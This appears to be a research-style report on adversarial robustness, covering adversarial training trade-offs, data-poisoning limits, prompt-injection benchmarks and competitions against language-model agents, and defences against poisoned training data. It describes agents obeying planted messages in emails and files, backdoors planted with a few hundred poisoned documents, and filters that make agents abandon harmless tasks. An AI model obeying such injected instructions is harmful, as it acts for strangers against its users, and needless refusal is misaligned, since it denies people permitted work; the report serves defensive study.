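The most common way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, in which the developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest robust risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes, it worked as follows:

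1. Take a batch of training photographs and shift each colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each photograph, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels.
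6. Go on to the next batch. When a photograph comes round again, attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem, under which, for smooth functions, a parameter change that lowers the loss at the worst $\delta$ also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

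The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large single-step attacks, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of altered images but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

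On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% of photographs correctly under a 20-step attack that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, standard accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack.

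### An example with an unavoidable trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Every input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each barely correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each follows a bell curve with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

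The average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves the mean to $-0.03y$, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

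Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. If the strong feature is correct with probability $p$ and a classifier's standard error is at most $e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p=0.95$, the bound on robust accuracy is $19e$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound rises to 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

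The bound holds regardless of the amount of training data, because the attack makes inputs from the two classes indistinguishable. If an input labelled +1 has a correct strong feature, the attack makes its weak features look exactly like those of the −1 class. The classifier cannot tell it from an ordinary −1 input whose strong feature is wrong, so any answer it gives is right in one case and wrong in the other. The strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked inputs and wrong in 5% of ordinary ones, so each percentage point of standard accuracy that the classifier gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

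### Are photographs like the example?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on real image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can shift an image by only 0.031. They found similar gaps in three other collections, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

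They also proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the gap between classes is wide enough. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker shifts an image by less than $r$, the shifted image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, half the measured gap is 0.106, more than three times the size of the attack. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the bell curves of the two classes overlap, so there is no such gap.

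The proof requires a gap between the classes across all possible images, but the measurements cover only the images in a collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect close pairs to be too rare to matter. The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because inputs with many features are nearly always far apart by this measure. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the example with 10,000 weak features, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is far larger than an attack of 0.06, so the collection would easily pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that example.

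Human vision is evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually permit only changes that people can't notice, so the changes don't make people less accurate. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows only that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy. Accuracy above that level might still depend on fragile features.

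Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

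### Too little data

Robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a task in which one labelled example is enough for high standard accuracy. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5, and the learner doesn't know which class has the positive mean for each feature. It can classify new examples accurately by using the feature values of its one example as the weights of a linear classifier.

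These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the classifier scores an ordinary new input, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can change the score by an amount proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and in that sum the noise accumulates. Changing every feature by 0.25 makes the classifier no better than chance. If the learner instead averages ten examples, the weights contain much less noise, and the same attack almost never succeeds.

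For an attack of fixed size, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this in their task. They also found that the problem is easier when every feature is either 1 or −1, because a classifier can remove small changes completely by rounding each value. Most pixels in images of handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, which helps explain why robustness reduces accuracy so little there.

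A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy, but it is less obvious why adversarial training would lower standard accuracy, since it only adds correctly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues explained this with linear regression. Suppose the correct answer equals feature A and doesn't depend on feature B, and neither feature varies in the training data. A learner that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data sets both to 0. Now add one correct example in which A, B and the answer are all 1. The learner then sets both coefficients to 0.5. If the variance of ordinary inputs is 1 for A and 10 for B, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25\times 1+0.25\times 10=2.75$. With enough varied examples, only the true coefficients would fit and the problem would disappear.

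Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy less as they used more training images. They also tested robust self-training, which makes use of unlabelled photographs. An ordinary classifier first labels 500,000 extra photographs, and a new network then learns from all the photographs by adversarial training.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
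|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra photographs raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on both unmodified and attacked images. They also helped the ordinary network a little, so its lead on unmodified images shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 rather than disappearing.

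### Choosing a balance

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{ordinary}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for a permitted change to push them across. The robust error is their sum. If a spam filter misclassifies 50 of 1,000 emails and an attacker could change its classification of another 300, the robust error is 5% + 30% = 35%.

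Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises any change in the network's answer under attack, whether or not the answer was correct, so it doesn't need labels. The developer sets the balance with the weight $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10:

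| Weight $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11 points and lowered standard accuracy by less than 2, while going from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered standard accuracy by 3.5. On handwritten digits, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

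These figures describe one network and one training method, so they don't establish a limit. Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout helped less with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where standard accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4.

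Zhang and colleagues also gave a theoretical example of the trade-off, but it is less convincing than their experiments. They divided a line into short intervals whose correct labels alternate, and let the attacker move a point into the neighbouring interval. A classifier that labels every point correctly then has a robust error of 100%. But the attacker's move changes the point's correct label, so the example reflects a badly chosen set of permitted changes more than a real conflict between robustness and accuracy.

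Making a model robust also requires more computing time. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, though faster methods exist.

### The cost on current leaderboards

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares published defences under the same threat model. In its main CIFAR-10 table, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 and succeeds by causing any wrong answer. RobustBench runs a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack on every model. It also takes account of adaptive attacks, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Developers' own tests tend to be less demanding. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for their best TRADES network, but the leaderboard lists it at 53.1%.

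Both accuracies have risen together over the years, as four of the entries show:

| Year | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the 2024 entry ranks first in the table. Networks also grew over this period, so the extra images don't account for all of the improvement. The leaderboard's ordinary model has a standard accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The 2018 entry's standard accuracy was 7.6 points lower than the ordinary model's, and the 2024 entry's was 1.1 points lower.

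This comparison understates the loss of accuracy, because the ordinary model is smaller than the robust ones and had no extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary network with extra photographs, and it reached 96.4%. Measured against that network, the loss would be 2.7 points, and a larger network with more data might do better still. Two entries on the leaderboard slightly exceed the ordinary model in this comparison, with standard accuracies of about 95.2% and robust accuracies of 68% to 70%. Each combines a robust network with a second network, and its robust accuracy is four to six points below the leader's.

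The leading model still fails under attack on about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly. Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%. Methods that certify robustness have generally lost more accuracy than adversarial training.

Whether the remaining cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary signs, so its designer may be tempted to do without robustness. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and suppose all errors are equally harmful. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

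$$a\times(\text{gain in robust accuracy})>(1-a)\times(\text{loss of standard accuracy})$$

For the 2018 network, this required attackers to have altered about 15% of all inputs, which few systems would ever face. For the 2024 network, the threshold is about 1.5%, and it falls to about 0.15% if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. Using the fairer estimate of 2.7 points would more than double the thresholds.

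### Accuracy after poisoning

When an attacker poisons the training data, some loss of accuracy may be beyond the reach of any defence. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988). For almost any kind of classifier, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below $e$ on every possible distribution of inputs once the malicious share of the training examples reaches

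$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the malicious share therefore has to stay under $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.99%.

Suppose the office's spam filter learns from 10,000 genuine emails, including 100 price enquiries of a new kind that staff have correctly labelled as not spam. An attacker adds 100 identical enquiries labelled as spam, so 0.99% of the 10,100 examples are malicious. The filter now has 100 of these enquiries with each label. It would have received the same collection if the enquiries were really spam and the attacker had added the "not spam" labels. No algorithm can tell these two situations apart from this data, so in at least one of them it will do no better than guess on the enquiries, which make up 1% of the mail. A bigger collection with the same proportions would not help, but a few labels from somebody the office trusts would.

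This limit applies to the worst possible poison. Halder and colleagues measured how cruder poison affects the general quality of language models. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, and added chat exchanges in which a trigger led to either random characters or French. They then compared each poisoned model with a clean one on ordinary text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, the relative rise in perplexity was approximately

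$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. It matters to a developer deciding how much poison to remove, because cutting the poison rate tenfold reduces the damage a hundredfold if $a=2$, tenfold if $a=1$, and only about threefold if $a=0.5$.

A smooth model would predict an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, the loss on clean data is $\theta^2$, and the loss on poisoned data is $(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the mixture minimises

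$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta^2+\varepsilon\,(\theta-1)^2$$

and the minimum is at $\theta=\varepsilon$. The poison has shifted the parameter by $\varepsilon$, so the loss on clean data has risen from 0 to $\varepsilon^2$. The same thing happens in any smooth model that starts from its best parameters. The bottom of a valley is flat, so a small step away from it raises the loss only by the square of the step. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires something that is not smooth in this sense. Stopping training before the model reaches the bottom would not be enough, because it adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ and not a fractional power.

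Their proposed explanation involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the regression model that they solved exactly, the learner limits how much any one example can count. Lowering the limit weakens the poison but also discards information from rare, extreme examples that are genuine. The best limit depends on the poison rate $\varepsilon$, and balancing the damage from poison against the lost information produces fractional exponents. In one case, the total loss at the best limit grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when there are few examples per parameter and with $\varepsilon$ when there are plenty.

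Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time plays a similar role in language models, because training ends before the models learn the features that take longest. This hypothesis depends on several assumptions about how the models train. The power law is an empirical fit to fairly small models, so it may not hold at the much lower poison rates that a real attacker could achieve.

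### Costs for language models

A language model can become more robust without losing any accuracy on benchmarks, but it often gets worse in other ways, such as wrongly refusing harmless requests. A filter that blocks malicious inputs will also block some harmless ones, and because attacks are rare, even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the office's filter catches 95% of prompt injections, wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails, and faces one injection in every 10,000 emails. At 1,000 emails a day, it raises about ten false alarms a day and catches one injection every ten or eleven days. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but flag more harmless emails, much like a higher $\beta$ in TRADES.

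False alarms make agents abandon harmless tasks. If an agent reads 20 documents for each task and stops whenever the same filter flags one, it abandons $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of harmless tasks. Limits on an agent's tools also block harmless tasks. For example, an agent that can't email anyone outside the office can't send invoices to an outside accountant.

Delay and extra computation are easier to overlook because they don't lower the quality of the answers that users eventually get, so benchmark scores don't reflect them. If a second model of the same size reads everything before the assistant does, the computation needed for reading roughly doubles and the user waits for both models. Asking an employee for approval can take hours.

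Some of these trade-offs are as unavoidable as the one in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. A security trainer and a criminal may send the same request for a convincing phishing email. A model that receives only the text has to help both or refuse both, however well its developers trained it. In principle, defending against prompt injection doesn't require this trade-off, because a model that kept perfect track of who supplied each piece of text could obey an employee and ignore a stranger who used the same words.

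### Which trade-offs are unavoidable?

The convincing impossibility results all rely on an attacker who can make an input, or a whole training set, look exactly like one that calls for a different answer. No learning method can tell the two apart without extra information, such as a trusted label or proof of who sent a request. For tiny changes to photographs, nobody has shown that this ambiguity is common enough to explain the loss of accuracy. The improvement on CIFAR-10 since 2018 suggests that most of the original loss came from the methods and data of the time, though the last few percentage points may be unavoidable.

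Robust training can raise standard accuracy when it teaches a model to ignore something irrelevant. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to recognise photographs that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees or shifted by about a tenth of their width. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. With extra unlabelled photographs, the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%. Rotating a photograph doesn't change what it shows, and objects are sometimes tilted in ordinary photographs too, so learning to ignore rotation helped with both kinds.

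The effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they had few training images and reduced it when they had many. The improvement was clearest for handwritten digits. This seems to contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that the loss of accuracy shrinks as data grow. Both findings could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks towards zero. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

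## Do larger and more capable models become robust on their own?

Larger models are not reliably more robust than smaller ones. Some companies' newest models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors did, but other companies' models have become more capable without getting much harder to attack.

Optimists expect models to become more robust as they understand more. An experienced employee who gets a stranger's email asking for last month's invoices won't send them, because the request makes no sense. A model that understood the office equally well might ignore the email for the same reason. But a more capable model is also better at following instructions, and if an injection fools it, it will carry out the attacker's request more competently. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger because a new model usually differs from the old one in several ways. It may be larger,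 reason for longer before answering, and have had more training against attacks.

### Size

For image classifiers, size helps if the developer also uses adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied the size of adversarially trained networks and the amount and quality of their data, and fitted curves to the results. Their best network leads RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, with 73.7% robust accuracy. The curves level off at about 90%, and getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. The researchers estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer clearly show the original object.

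In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked language models ranging from under ten million to 12 billion parameters on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without defensive training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to become robust, and their resistance often carried over better to new kinds of attack. Attackers still had an advantage, because when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to succeed equally often. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers.

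*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict robustness when it tested five families of jailbreaks on seven models from five developers. The models covered a narrow range of sizes, from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and their robustness ranking changed with the definition of a successful attack.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares much larger models. Reflection planted the same malicious message in the emails and files that 11 open models had to read during simulated office tasks. Inkling 1T obeyed it in 43.4% of 949 trials, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. The previous version, DeepSeek V4 Flash, obeyed in 17.9% of trials, and the more capable V4 Pro in 0.9%. Capability may therefore have helped within one generation, but updating the weaker model helped at least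 as much.

Reflection then added a few sentences to the models' instructions, telling them to treat such content as data and ignore any orders in it. Inkling's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. Inkling could evidently recognise the planted message all along, but did not ignore it by default. A model can therefore understand an attack without resisting it, though this test used only a single fixed message that did not try to get around the new instructions.

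Larger size does not obviously protect models against poisoned training data either. Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in each.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

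The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total, and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants did not know which model they were attacking.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the link was weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a correlation of −0.31. If there were no real link, chance alone would produce one this strong about three times in ten. With only 13 models, however, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, success rates fell as capability rose, from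 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, the most robust model, had apparently learned to resist the simpler attacks but still shared some deeper weaknesses with the rest. One attack template, with only small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

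### Reasoning time

Longer reasoning might help a model notice that an instruction came from the wrong person. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer without training them on the attacks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request was harmful, and some attacks worked by making the model think too little or unproductively.

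Tests of newer models are less consistent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for two other Claude models with and without reasoning. Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to write injections, had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
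| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, newer attacker | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Coding, newer attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Operating a computer | Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in four of the six comparisons. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered whenever a filter detected hacking-related content. In the competition, 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. Reasoning probably helps more often than it hurts, but it can't replace training against attacks.

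### From one generation to the next

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results on 28 scenarios. With 15 tries, an attacker had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. OpenAI's models hardly improved from one version to the next, with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

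If general capability were enough, both companies' new models should have become clearly more robust. Anthropic probably gained more from training aimed at injection, although the benchmark doesn't isolate that effect from everything else that changed. Comparisons between companies are also imperfect because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection, but tested the others through their public services, which may include such protection.

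The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes an optimistic view of the July results. With additional safeguards, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, Anthropic's less capable model. Schneier (2026) is more cautious in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He considers preventing injection "impossible in the general case" but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

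By September, Gray Swan had added attacks from newer competitions and expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the best result, with a 1.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 tries. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. But the figure for Opus 5 had risen from 2.0% to 4.8% in less than two months, probably because the newer attacks were better. Anthropic's filters had also started sending some requests to older models, but this doesn't seem to explain the increase, since attacks on this benchmark were no more likely to succeed when those models answered.

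Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Many small chances

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is tried enough times, as it did for the spammer who tested millions of versions of an advertisement. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$.

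In July, a single try against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Fifteen independent tries would then succeed with probability $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%. The benchmark's figure was 2.0%. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The other models show the same pattern:

| Model and month | One try | 15 tries, if independent | 15 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
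| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The difference matters far more over thousands of tries. At 0.2% a try, independence would give an attacker an 86% chance of success within 1,000 tries and 99.8% within 3,000. But the same two July figures for Opus 5 also fit a very different picture. Suppose that only one situation in thirty is vulnerable, and that each try there works 6% of the time. The average success rate is then $0.06/30=0.2\%$, and the chance of success within 15 tries is

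$$\frac{1-0.94^{15}}{30}\approx 2.0\%$$

After 1,000 tries, the chance would still be only 3.3%, because in 29 out of 30 situations the attack would never succeed. The benchmark's results for up to 15 tries can't show whether an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail.

Tries are not independent because some situations are much easier to attack than others, and repeating an attack where it can't work achieves nothing. If the probability $p$ varies between situations but stays constant within each, then

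$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

so assuming independence can only overstate the chance of success. The competition offers a rough check. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. At a uniform rate of 0.5%, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in February, which VentureBeat reported, show an even larger gap. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. With independent attempts, eight would have been enough.

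### Attackers who learn

The inequality assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A real attacker can study what went wrong and write a better message, so the hundredth try may be much more likely to work than the first. In the competition, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Against some models, successes came faster after participants apparently discovered an effective strategy and reused it.

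A benchmark made of old attacks does not measure this learning. Gray Swan collected its attacks by targeting other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the participants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody tried to find the tested models' own weaknesses.

A better attacker can change the result substantially. Gray Swan trained the newer version of Shade for longer than the old one and on a wider variety of attacks. In the same 40 coding scenarios, 90.9% of its attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the older version, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 56.9% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios.

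Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when Anthropic's filters had passed the request to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but those requests were not a random sample, because the filters had diverted the ones that looked most like hacking, which may well have included the most effective injections.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the evaluation. Outsiders usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and every failed attempt risks detection. Both obstacles are smaller for an attacker who can subscribe to the same assistant, practise on it with a made-up inbox, and send the intended victim only the message that worked.

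## How can developers limit the effect of poisoned training data?

Developers can restrict where their training data comes from, remove examples that look unusual, and examine the finished model. These measures work fairly well against crude poisoning. They are much less effective against false claims written in ordinary prose, or against attackers who know which checks a developer runs.

### Where the data came from

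The simplest precaution is to record each example's provenance, meaning where it came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. These records let a developer leave out risky sources and undo damage later, though they don't reveal poisoned data by themselves. If an office finds that an attacker controlled a staff account in May, it can delete every "not spam" label from that account and retrain its spam filter.

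A trustworthy website may let strangers comment, so developers need to check more than which site a page comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments more strictly than the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and flagging text that appears between two crawls. They did not test these measures. At most 23% of the pages with comment sections in their data accepted comments without an account, so even if developers gave those pages less weight, an attacker willing to register could still target most of the rest.

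A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and practically any change to the contents changes the code. Checksums help with datasets that are lists of web addresses, where an attacker may have bought an expired domain and replaced its contents. If the list includes a checksum for each item, the developer can discard every download that doesn't match. This also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons, and it doesn't remove poison that predates the list.

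A developer can also limit how much any one source contributes. In the earlier spam example, a firm gave its competitor's name a spam score of 0.91 by sending 100 junk emails that mentioned it. If the office accepted at most five training emails per sender, the score would be only 0.33. But the firm could raise the score back to 0.91 by sending five emails from each of twenty addresses, so the limit works only if the office can tell who is behind each address.

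### Filters and rewriting

Most developers clean web text before training, mainly to improve its quality. Deduplication removes repeated documents, which should stop someone who publishes the same page thousands of times. It had no effect on the malicious comments in tests by Graf and colleagues, probably because each comment was part of a different page. Quality filters judge how a document is written but don't check whether it is true, and one comment that passed them claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

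Attackers may not gain much from tailoring their text to these filters, though. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. A few dozen words probably have little effect on the score of a whole page.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects poisoned data, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in documents that had already passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

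| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Trigger phrase before a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Content of a harmful answer | 70.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the crude poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a good paraphrase should preserve meaning. Rewriting would still make simple backdoors harder to plant. If 250 poisoned documents had to survive, an attacker would need to plant about 21,000 containing random characters, or about 3,700 containing the trigger for harmful answers.

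### Removing outliers

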